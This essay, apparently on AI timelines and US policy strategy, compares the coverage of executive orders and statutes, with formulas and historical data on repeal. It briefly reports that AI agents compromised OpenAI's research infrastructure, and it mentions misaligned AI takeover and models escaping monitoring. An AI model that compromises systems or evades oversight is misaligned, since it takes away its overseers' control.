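# How AI timelines change the value of durable and quick policy wins

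## Timelines, the critical period and the two kinds of policy win

Governments regulate AI through measures that differ greatly in how quickly they can be adopted and how long they last. A US president can sign an executive order within weeks, and a successor can cancel it just as fast. Congress may take years to pass a statute, and its duties may not begin until years later, but it is hard to repeal. Which of the two does more good depends partly on AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect, ideally with a probability for each year.

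Suppose that early in 2027 a president could order federal agencies to test the most capable AI models before release. The next president takes office in January 2029 and may revoke the order the same day. Suppose also that the same effort, directed at Congress instead, would produce a statute requiring the same tests, but only from 2030. If the most dangerous stage of AI development comes in 2028, only the order covers it. If it comes in 2034, the statute probably covers it, but the order may have been revoked five years earlier.

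### Orders, rules and statutes

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Its force comes from the Constitution or from powers Congress has already granted. It can steer what agencies buy, test and investigate, but it can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Courts can block an order that exceeds the president's powers. Congress can override one by statute, though the president who signed it would normally veto the bill.

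Agency rules bind companies, within the limits of the statute the agency is carrying out. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the important ones and then issues a final rule, which commonly takes a year or more. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on airbags and automatic seat belts, an agency that withdraws a rule has also had to give reasons that stand up in court. Congress can cancel a rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, in the first months after the agency issues it. Rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the comment stage and apply on the day the agency publishes them, and the agency can drop them as quickly.

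A statute needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate (in practice 60 of the 100 senators, to end debate on most bills) and the president's signature. Without the signature, it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Repeal requires the same steps. But courts can strike a statute down, a hostile administration can enforce it weakly, and a later Congress can refuse to fund it, so a law can have little effect even if it is never repealed. Statutes also tend to take effect slowly, because Congress delays the date when the duties begin or leaves the details to an agency, which then has to write rules.

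A *quick policy* is a measure, typically an executive order, that can take effect within months and that one official or agency can undo. A *durable policy*, typically a statute, takes years to adopt and apply, and undoing it takes a new majority or a treaty change. Treaties and European Union regulations are also durable policies. Ordinary agency rules fall between the two, while foreign-affairs rules work like quick policy. These labels describe how hard a measure is to undo, which is only a rough guide to how long it will last, since an order that nobody minds can outlive several presidents.

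### The critical period

The *critical period* is the months or years when decisions about the most powerful AI systems most affect whether the outcome is good or catastrophic. For example, a company might have to decide whether to hand its research over to AI systems, or whether to keep training a model it can no longer monitor.

The length of the critical period matters as well as when it starts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides AI progress into milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from the first to the second. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters,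 set a minimum of six months for a quarter of his simulated runs and a maximum of two, five or ten years for three quarters of them. Six months could fit inside one presidency. Five years would include at least one presidential election, and an executive order in force at the start might be revoked partway through.

The critical period is also different from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. People use that term too loosely for it to date anything. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026, that an article in *Nature* already counted current systems as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but calls the matter debatable. For planning, Ord prefers the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. The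 essay gives three examples of what would qualify: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. These could come years apart. The first is the closest to what the critical period is about, and it could come before mass unemployment.

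Some important decisions about AI systems will probably come before the public sees those systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an early example. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. In July, it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The company made this training decision internally, and it was not tied to a release.

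### What forecasters expect

Forecasters mostly give dates for capabilities, so dating the critical period requires judging which capability lies nearest to it. Kokotajlo's forecast is a convenient place to start because Ord's essay breaks it down by presidential term, and the next change of president is the first real test of whether an executive order lasts. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought reported in March 2026 that Kokotajlo gave this a 28% chance of arriving in the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still.

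That split is now out of date. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was then multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given that less than a 4% chance. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. The group's members also give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

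The clearest comparison with Kokotajlo's March estimate comes from a podcast later that month, in which he debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and for years a standard example of someone with long timelines. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. The present term ends less than three weeks into 2029, so Kokotajlo's estimate for this term had risen from 28% to more than 50% in eight months.

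The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates, based on a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The table compares the survey's medians with other estimates from 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
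| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| OpenAI, September | Automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target: March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
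| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, April–May | The same | Median 2050; middle half from 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Ord still held to 2038 in July, before METR's report. OpenAI's date is a goal the company has set itself. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's planned system as one that could set its own research questions. That is much less than an AI for which a company would give up its whole research staff, so OpenAI could meet its target some time before Lifland and colleagues' milestone is reached.

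### How much of the gap is about dates

The forecasts in that table differ by more than twenty years, partly because they use different milestones. The survey's AI must be commercially available, beat strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. A system that a company used only for its own research would not count as commercially available, however dangerous it was, so the critical period could begin long before the survey's milestone.

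The survey's medians also need a correction in the other direction, because they assume the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the experts expect the event later than the headline year suggests.

Forecasters also attach different conditions to their dates. The AI Futures Project had never made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and its members had assumed different things. Since August, its forecasts have described what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. Someone could fully accept those forecasts and still expect the events to come years later, for instance because of a treaty.

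People also disagree about what follows once AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often grant that such automation is near, but argue that obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields will delay AI that is better than experts at everything. If they are right, the superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 and the survey's milestone in the 2040s, and both forecasts would be correct.

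The gap between forecasts also looks wider than it is because forecasters use different terms, some for a possible disaster and others for different levels of AI ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to METR's report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, while his earlier median of 2032 was for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does.

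People still disagree when they answer the same question, but the gap looks smaller. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, thirteen years later. When both estimate the chance of better-than-expert AI before 2029, their answers differ by a factor of about two and a half. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gives a 20% chance that it arrives before the next president takes office.

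Every one of these distributions is also wide in itself, and a simple version of the AI Futures Project's August model shows why. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady interval. If the uplift is *u* today, the doubling time is *d*, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait is

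*T* = *d* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians in August were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20. With these values, the quantity has to double a little over four times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date moves up to November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the date moves back to the spring of 2030. Changing one input at a time therefore produces dates almost two and a half years apart, even for the earliest milestone in the chain. Halstead thought even the full model was overconfident, and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

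Recent forecasting results suggest leaning towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also appears to have underestimated how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time. Its median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but a model had already passed three hours when the survey closed in May. This is a reason to doubt the panel's forecasts of near-term progress, but a weaker reason to doubt dates in the 2040s, because an obstacle outside AI research would not have shown up yet.

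The forecasts also change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 in February 2024, 2028 a year later and the end of 2029 by August 2025. In March 2026 it was 2030, and by November it had moved back to 2028 or earlier.

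## Calculating whether a policy will be in force when it matters

The opening example compared an order and a statute for a critical period with a known date. When nobody knows the date, the comparison has to cover every year in which the period might begin, with each year weighted by the probability that the period begins then.

### The parts of the calculation

Suppose a group can put a fixed amount of staff time and money into one policy. The value of doing so is roughly

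value = *p* × *C* × *E* + *B*

Here *p* is the chance that officials adopt the policy. *C* is its coverage, the probability that, once adopted, it is in force when the critical period arrives. *E* is how much good the policy does if it is in force then. *B* is the other good it is expected to do, either before the critical period or through effects that outlast its repeal.

These quantities affect one another. Sponsors can often raise *p* by weakening the text, which lowers *E*. Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, complains that industry lobbying weakened the laws on frontier developers that California and New York passed in 2025. California's law requires a company to publish a safety policy but doesn't require the policy to be good. A law like that could have excellent coverage and still do little.

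The chance of adoption also changes from month to month. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" and urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, even an imperfect one. Lehane is chief global affairs officer at OpenAI, which would have to obey the law, so he is lobbying as well as assessing the timing.

Coverage depends on the arrival rate λ, the repeal rate *h*, and the lead time *L*. The arrival rate is the chance per year that the critical period begins, given that it has not begun yet. If λ and *h* are constant, calculating coverage takes two steps.

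First, the policy has to take effect before the critical period begins. If that takes *L* years and the critical period has a constant arrival rate λ, the chance of meeting this condition is *e*^(−λ*L*). Ord makes this kind of adjustment in the Forethought essay for a book that needs about five years to have an impact. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The calculation for a book ends there because, unlike a policy, a book cannot be repealed.

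A policy has to survive as well. Once it applies, either the critical period or repeal comes first. In any short interval the chances of the two are in the ratio λ to *h*, so the critical period comes first with probability λ/(λ + *h*). Multiplying the two steps gives

coverage = *e*^(−λ*L*) × λ/(λ + *h*)

For each date *t* after *L*, the probability density of arrival is λ*e*^(−λ*t*) and the chance that the policy has survived is *e*^(−*h*(*t* − *L*)). Integrating their product from *L* to infinity also gives the formula above.

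### An illustrative order and statute

Forecasters usually give a median, and λ is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait in years. To use round numbers for illustration, an executive order might have a lead time of half a year and a repeal rate of 0.2 per year, so that it lasts five years on average. A statute might have a lead time of three and a half years and a repeal rate of 0.03, so that it lasts 33 years on average.

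With a median of two years, λ is about 0.35. The order has an 84% chance of applying in time and, if it does, a 63% chance that the critical period comes before repeal, so its overall chance of being in force when the critical period comes is 53%. For the statute, the two chances are 30% and 92%, and the overall chance is 27%. The table repeats the calculation for longer medians and adds three results explained below it.

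| Median wait | Coverage of the order | Coverage of the statute | Relative gain if the order's repeal rate halves | Relative gain if the statute applies a year sooner | Chance of adoption at which the statute matches an order with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 27% | 22% | 41% | 97% |
| 4 years | 43% | 46% | 37% | 19% | 46% |
| 12 years | 22% | 54% | 63% | 6% | 20% |

The two policies are equally likely to be in force when it matters if the median AI timeline is about 3.6 years. Some current forecasts are shorter than that and others are longer, so two people who agree on all the political questions could still rank the policies in opposite orders.

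Neither policy has much better than an even chance of being in force when it matters, whatever the median wait. The order's coverage peaks at about 56%, when the median wait is a little over a year, and the statute's peaks at about 55%, when the median wait is close to nine years. The peaks are nearly equal because a policy's maximum coverage depends only on its lead time multiplied by its repeal rate, which is 0.1 for the order and 0.105 for the statute.

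Someone who gives equal weight to a two-year and a twelve-year median should average the coverages, which gives 38% for the order and 41% for the statute. Averaging the medians first gives seven years, with coverage of 32% for the order and 54% for the statute. Ord warns against planning around a single date, and doing so here makes the statute look much better than the order when the two are nearly equal.

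Most forecasts also don't fit a constant arrival rate, which always makes the coming year the most likely year of arrival. Kokotajlo's distribution in March peaked in 2028. Ord's 80% interval was 3 to 100 years, whereas a constant rate with the same median gives an interval of about 2 to 40 years. Instead of using the formula, anyone with a full distribution can multiply each year's arrival probability by the chance that the policy is in force that year, and add the results.

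### Making an order last or a statute faster

The table's middle columns are for a group that has already chosen its policy and wants to improve it. Halving the order's repeal rate multiplies its coverage by (λ + *h*)/(λ + *h*/2), which matters most when the wait is long. Cutting a year from the statute's lead time multiplies its coverage by *e*^λ, which matters most when the wait is short. So people with short timelines who are working on a statute should focus on making its duties begin sooner, and people with long timelines who are working on an order should focus on making its repeal less likely. With a median of twelve years, even the statute gains more from a halved repeal rate (21%) than from starting a year sooner (6%).

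A group can lower its policy's repeal rate, *h*, by building a coalition across both parties, but this takes time and so lengthens *L*. In an exchange over *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, part of a seven-post series on AI governance, one participant called it careless to push for an executive order that only one party supports, and wanted at least some Republicans to endorse a proposal publicly first. Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* for working through lasting bipartisan coalitions, because nobody knows who will hold power when the chance to change policy comes.

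By the same arithmetic, weakening a statute by a fifth to get it into force sooner is worthwhile if it saves more than about eight months when the median timeline is two years, fifteen months when it is four years, or almost four years when it is twelve. Brundage's advice for 2026 was to aim for 80% of the risk reduction with 20% of the effort that a slower world would have allowed. That advice is sound if timelines are as short as Brundage believes, but with a median of twelve years, sponsors should usually hold out for the stronger text.

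### Unequal chances of adoption

So far both policies have been certain to pass. In practice a president may be willing to sign an order that Congress would never enact, or Congress may be close to a deal that the president's advisers would not put in an order. If the other benefits, *B*, are equal, the statute is worth as much as the order when its chance of adoption is

*p*(statute) = *p*(order) × [*C*(order) × *E*(order)] / [*C*(statute) × *E*(statute)]

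The last column of the table shows the chance a statute needs of passing to match an order with the same effect and a 50% chance of being issued. At a median of two years, the statute needs a 97% chance, and if the order's chance were above about 51%, even a statute that was certain to pass could not match it. At a median of twelve years, the statute needs only a 20% chance.

Assuming that the order and the statute do equal good while in force favors the order, because an order cannot create new duties for companies unless an existing law authorizes them. If the statute would do twice as much good while in force, its break-even chances of passing halve, to 49%, 23% and 10%. Someone who expects the critical period within two years could therefore still reasonably work on a bill, if it had about an even chance of passing and would do something no order could.

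### Changes of government

The risk of repeal is rarely constant. An executive order is fairly safe while the president who signed it stays in office, and most at risk in the first days of the next administration. The president who signed it may still reverse it, though. When Donald Trump signed an AI order in June 2026 after long resisting regulation, Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* warned that he could easily change course again.

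Suppose, as an extreme case, that the next president is certain to revoke the order on the first day and nobody revokes it sooner. If work on the order starts four years before that day, its coverage is 59%, 42% and 18% at the three medians, close to the figures for a constant repeal rate. If work starts two years before, coverage is 34%, 21% and 8%, and the median at which the order and the statute tie falls from 3.6 years to about 2.3. Assuming a constant repeal rate therefore overstates the coverage of orders begun halfway through a term, and the present term is about halfway through.

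When forecasts are divided by presidential term, the calculation needs no formula. On Kokotajlo's figures from March, the critical period has a 28% chance of falling in the present term, so an order that ends in January 2029 has at most a 28% chance of being in force during that period. A statute that first applies in January 2029 has at most a 72% chance. Both chances could be lower, because the critical period might begin before the president signs the order, and Congress might repeal the statute before it is needed.

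Most policies are neither certain to survive nor certain to end. If an order already in force has a 50% chance of surviving each change of administration, its coverage on the March figures is at most 28 + 17.5 + 3.25 + 3, or about 52%. The last number treats everything after January 2037 as one presidency. A statute that begins in January 2029 and has a 90% chance of surviving each later change has 66% coverage. To match it, the order would need about a 70% chance of surviving each change.

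Newer forecasts can reverse the ranking. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the probability of reaching the same milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. At 65%, the order's ceiling is at least 65% and the statute's is at most 35%. At 35%, the statute could still rank higher. Eight months of news about AI research put the ranking in doubt, though neither policy had changed.

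### Whether only a policy in force counts

The coverage formula gives a policy credit only if it is in force when the critical period begins. This assumes that the policy does nothing useful beforehand and has no effects after it ends. It also assumes that repeal becomes neither more nor less likely as the critical period approaches, and that the policy doesn't change when the period begins. Finally, it assumes that governments can't write new rules in time and that the critical period is short compared with the life of the policy. None of these assumptions is quite true, and correcting some of them changes how policies rank.

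Early rules can leave behind information and trained staff. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that finding scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. They favour early reporting rules partly because agencies would learn to collect and share sensitive information by doing it. Staff can also outlast the order they worked under. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, says that the Trump administration rescinded earlier AI orders but restructured the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rather than closing it.

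How much this matters depends on the median. Suppose a repealed policy of either kind keeps a fixed fraction of its effect. The chance that the order comes into force and is then repealed before the critical period is 49% at a four-year median and 75% at a twelve-year median. For the order to match the statute, the fraction need only be a tenth at the four-year median, but it would have to be two thirds at the twelve-year median.

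For a team that knows how to test models, a tenth is easy to believe but two thirds is not, because a later government can leave the team out. CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration, yet Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the June order gave it no role. According to a person familiar with the matter, CAISI also had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order.

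A quick policy can also shorten the lead time of a durable one. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) argues that the June order lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, even though it rules out mandatory licensing. If that groundwork saves Congress a year, the statute gains the 41%, 19% or 6% shown in the table, and the order deserves part of the credit even if a later president revokes it.

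A policy could also do more harm than good beforehand. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that policymakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting, because early rules cut short the period in which people learn how a new tool behaves. This objection is strongest against durable policies, since a mistaken statute is as hard to repeal as a good one. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare rather than regulate heavily now, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

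Obsolescence works in the formula like repeal. Suppose the illustrative statute also has a 10% annual rate of becoming irrelevant because the technology has moved on. Its effective repeal rate rises from 0.03 to 0.13, and its coverage at a twelve-year median falls from 54% to 25%, barely above the order's 22%. AI laws look especially exposed to obsolescence. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning system.

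Drafters can reduce the risk that a law becomes obsolete by fixing the goal in the statute and leaving the details open. Winter and Bullock suggest letting an agency update the definition of a frontier model, and writing rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. *AI and Policy 1/3* gives the example of the Climate Change Act, which sets targets for carbon removal without fixing the method. But an agency that can tighten a definition can also loosen it, and the risk that it will quietly undo the law this way offsets some of the protection against obsolescence.

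### When repeal and the critical period are connected

The formula treats repeal and the arrival of the critical period as independent, but one government can influence both. Suppose an election is equally likely to produce a cautious government or a permissive one. The cautious government would keep a rule, and the critical period would have a 20% chance of beginning during its term. The permissive government would repeal the rule and let companies move faster, and the chance would be 60%. On average, the rule has a 50% chance of surviving and the critical period has a 40% chance of beginning. Multiplying these gives coverage of 20% for the term, but the true figure is 10% because the rule survives only under the government that makes the critical period less likely.

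The connection can also run the other way. Transformer argued that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond on national security grounds, and that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had destroyed the case for leaving AI alone. If that pattern holds, rules become easier to adopt and harder to repeal as the danger grows. Coverage would then be better than the formula suggests, especially for orders, and there would be less reason to pass anything early. But the June order is only one instance, and it was voluntary. Visible danger made a reluctant president act, but that is weaker evidence that danger would lead a president to impose binding rules on companies.

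A policy that slows AI development also changes the arrival rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, added a simulation of the leading model's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Mowshowitz points out that timelines become longer if companies or governments agree to limit the pace. In the formula, delaying the critical period by a year raises a statute's coverage exactly as much as cutting a year from its lead time. At a two-year median, an order that causes a one-year delay raises the coverage of a later statute by 41%. If no later policy follows the order, the delay could do harm by moving the critical period from a year when the order is in force to one when it no longer is.

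Governments might also rewrite every rule during the crisis itself. The quality of the available drafts and advisers would then matter much more than whether an earlier rule had survived. Watney's plan is to develop policy ambitiously now so that well-vetted ideas are "on the shelf" when an unpredictable opening comes. Participants in the exchange over *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* called a version of this the "wait for a crisis" strategy, in which advocates prepare legislation, discuss it widely and hold it until Congress is ready.

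The strategy works only if a crisis lasts long enough for Congress to act. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until events are under way, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. Most of those would come from the executive branch, using powers it already had. A statute that grants emergency powers might therefore be worth more in a sudden crisis than one that sets detailed duties, since a president could use the powers against a danger nobody had foreseen.

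### A critical period that lasts for years

Estimating when the critical period starts is enough only if the period is short. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* places the greatest danger in the transition from AI that does human-level work at scale to AI with superhuman planning and research abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the length of a similar transition, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten.

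If a rule must be in force for the whole of a critical period that lasts *D* years, its coverage is multiplied by a further factor of *e*^(−*hD*). For a four-year period, that factor is 45% for the illustrative order and 89% for the statute. At a two-year median, the order had almost twice the statute's coverage before this adjustment, but both now have 24%. At a four-year median, the statute now has 41% coverage and the order has 19%.

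Requiring unbroken protection may be too strict, since a rule that covers half of the important decisions still does some good. The alternative is to measure the share of the critical period during which the rule is in force. A statute then counts even if it takes effect partway through the period. With a two-year median and a four-year critical period, the statute is in force for 58% of the period on average and the order for 47%, so the order no longer leads even at the median that favored it most under the stricter requirement.

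That result assumes decisions are spread evenly over the four years, but they may be bunched at the beginning. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a given capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. If that point comes six months into a four-year transition, a statute that takes effect in the second year will come too late to make a difference.

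### Weighting timelines by the importance of decisions

Ord, replying to comments on the Forethought essay, said the forecast was meant to estimate "when one has to have one's AI-related impact by". That treats transformative AI as a deadline. A proposal called DIAL (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage) instead spreads 100% of the importance of all decisions about AI over the years in which people will make them, including years after the most dangerous systems exist. It then weights each year by leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if that timeline is correct.

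The worked example is a career choice. Someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the degree makes no difference. If the deadline is the end of 2033, the two options tie exactly, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. If a probability distribution replaces the fixed deadline, getting the degree is slightly better.

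The next step is to replace capability dates with decision dates. One AI safety researcher roughly estimates that 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than the same researcher's forecast for the full automation of AI research, which gave it a 50% chance by March 2031. Through 2036, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

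Adjusting for leverage reverses the answer, with the degree now scoring about 61 and starting work immediately scoring 87. The example multiplies the weight of work before 2029 by three and work after 2036 by one third, on the grounds that fewer people are working on the problem now and that it is easier to target companies, techniques and politicians that are already known. After rescaling to total 100%, the weights for the four periods are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

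This result depends on the multipliers, which have little support. They come from a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a somewhat different question, and according to the proposal they may be totally wrong. The degree stops being worthwhile once early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036, so the conclusion would hold even with a multiplier much smaller than three. It would not hold if leverage were equal, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the assumption that shorter timelines offer more leverage.

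Weighting by decision importance alone strongly favours the statute. An order that ends in January 2029 could cover at most 15% of what matters, while a statute that begins then could cover up to 85%. With the leverage weights, these maximums become 44% and 56%.

Some of that adjustment may be double counting. If an order is easier to win now because the politicians are known, its chance of adoption already reflects that. The discount on later years makes more sense as an allowance for what other people will do, since a statute that binds companies in 2038 is worth less if a worried Congress would have passed it by then anyway. Even with the years after 2036 discounted, the order's ceiling exceeds the statute's only if work before 2029 counts almost four times as much as work in the next eight years.

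## How long executive orders, laws and treaties have lasted

The illustrative order and statute had round-number repeal rates of 20% and 3% a year. In studies of real policies, the typical order, law or treaty has lasted longer than those rates imply. But the averages mix routine measures with bitterly contested ones, and AI policy is probably more like the contested ones.

### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates how likely an order is to end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how circumstances change that likelihood. Orders were more likely to be revoked under a president whose politics differed from the signer's. They lasted longer if they were signed under divided government, when the party opposing the president controls at least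 one chamber of Congress. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to the higher quality and wider agreement that result from conflict between the branches.

Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president, and reran the analysis. Each political condition, including divided government, could appear to raise the risk of revocation, lower it or make no clear difference, depending on the control variables used. The results for disagreement between presidents were the most robust.

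Lowande and Poznansky therefore used a simpler measure for the nearly 6,500 orders that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021, which was whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked 11% of the orders in that term, or about 3% a year, and about a quarter over the whole period. Roughly four in ten revocations therefore came in the next term, and an order that survived it was much less likely to be revoked in any given year afterwards.

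Some orders are harder to undo than others. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that sell land, move property or assign staff to a new purpose, and 30% of orders that work only as long as officials keep carrying them out. An order telling agencies to test AI models would mostly belong to the second group, because agencies would have to keep running the tests.

Party control made a large difference within that second group. Suppose a president signs such an order while their party controls Congress. The coefficients in Lowande and Poznansky's simplest model imply a 28% chance that a successor from the other party, whose party also controls Congress, will revoke it during the next full term. The chance over the same period is 8% if the signer's party keeps both the presidency and Congress. A 28% chance over four years is about 8% a year, still well below the 20%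 in the illustration.

Much of the risk also falls just after a change of president, which an annual rate doesn't show. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Presidents were less willing to change earlier orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress and when many voters disapproved of them, so whether an order lasts depends partly on the next president's political strength.

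Later presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. These groups overlap, and half of the orders are in none of them. Amendments were usually modest, and fewer than 1% of them essentially rewrote an order.

### Orders that survive only on paper

In 1986, Ronald Reagan signed an order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones. Those revocations make up about 23% of the total in Thrower's data, and leaving them out weakens Thrower's main results. The White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive". They had counted as surviving until then, although most had served their purpose long before.

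Agencies probably also don't follow many of the orders that no president has revoked. A president doesn't have to revoke an order before agencies stop following it, and they may never have followed it at all. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* examines 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 and finds that agencies were more likely to act if the order was specific and they had the capacity to carry it out. Agencies with more independence from the president responded less to orders that the White House had written without them. An order to test AI models could therefore remain in force for years without protecting anyone if the agency had no staff able to run the tests.

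An executive order's effects can also outlast the order itself. In 2015, Obama ordered police forces to return some surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. They did so within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of what came back. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what equipment the police held. An AI order could have similarly lasting effects if, for example, it made agencies publish what they had learned about dangerous models. Orders with such direct consequences were the majority until the early 1950s, but have been about one in five since Reagan took office.

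### Laws that only just passed

Long-lived laws may just be popular ones that would have passed sooner or later anyway. To account for this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing (usually 50%). A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same support as one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the policies that passed and those that failed should come mostly from the result itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

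Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be operating 20, 40 or 100 years later, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. If the policies that passed had disappeared at a constant rate, that rate would have been about 0.2% a year.

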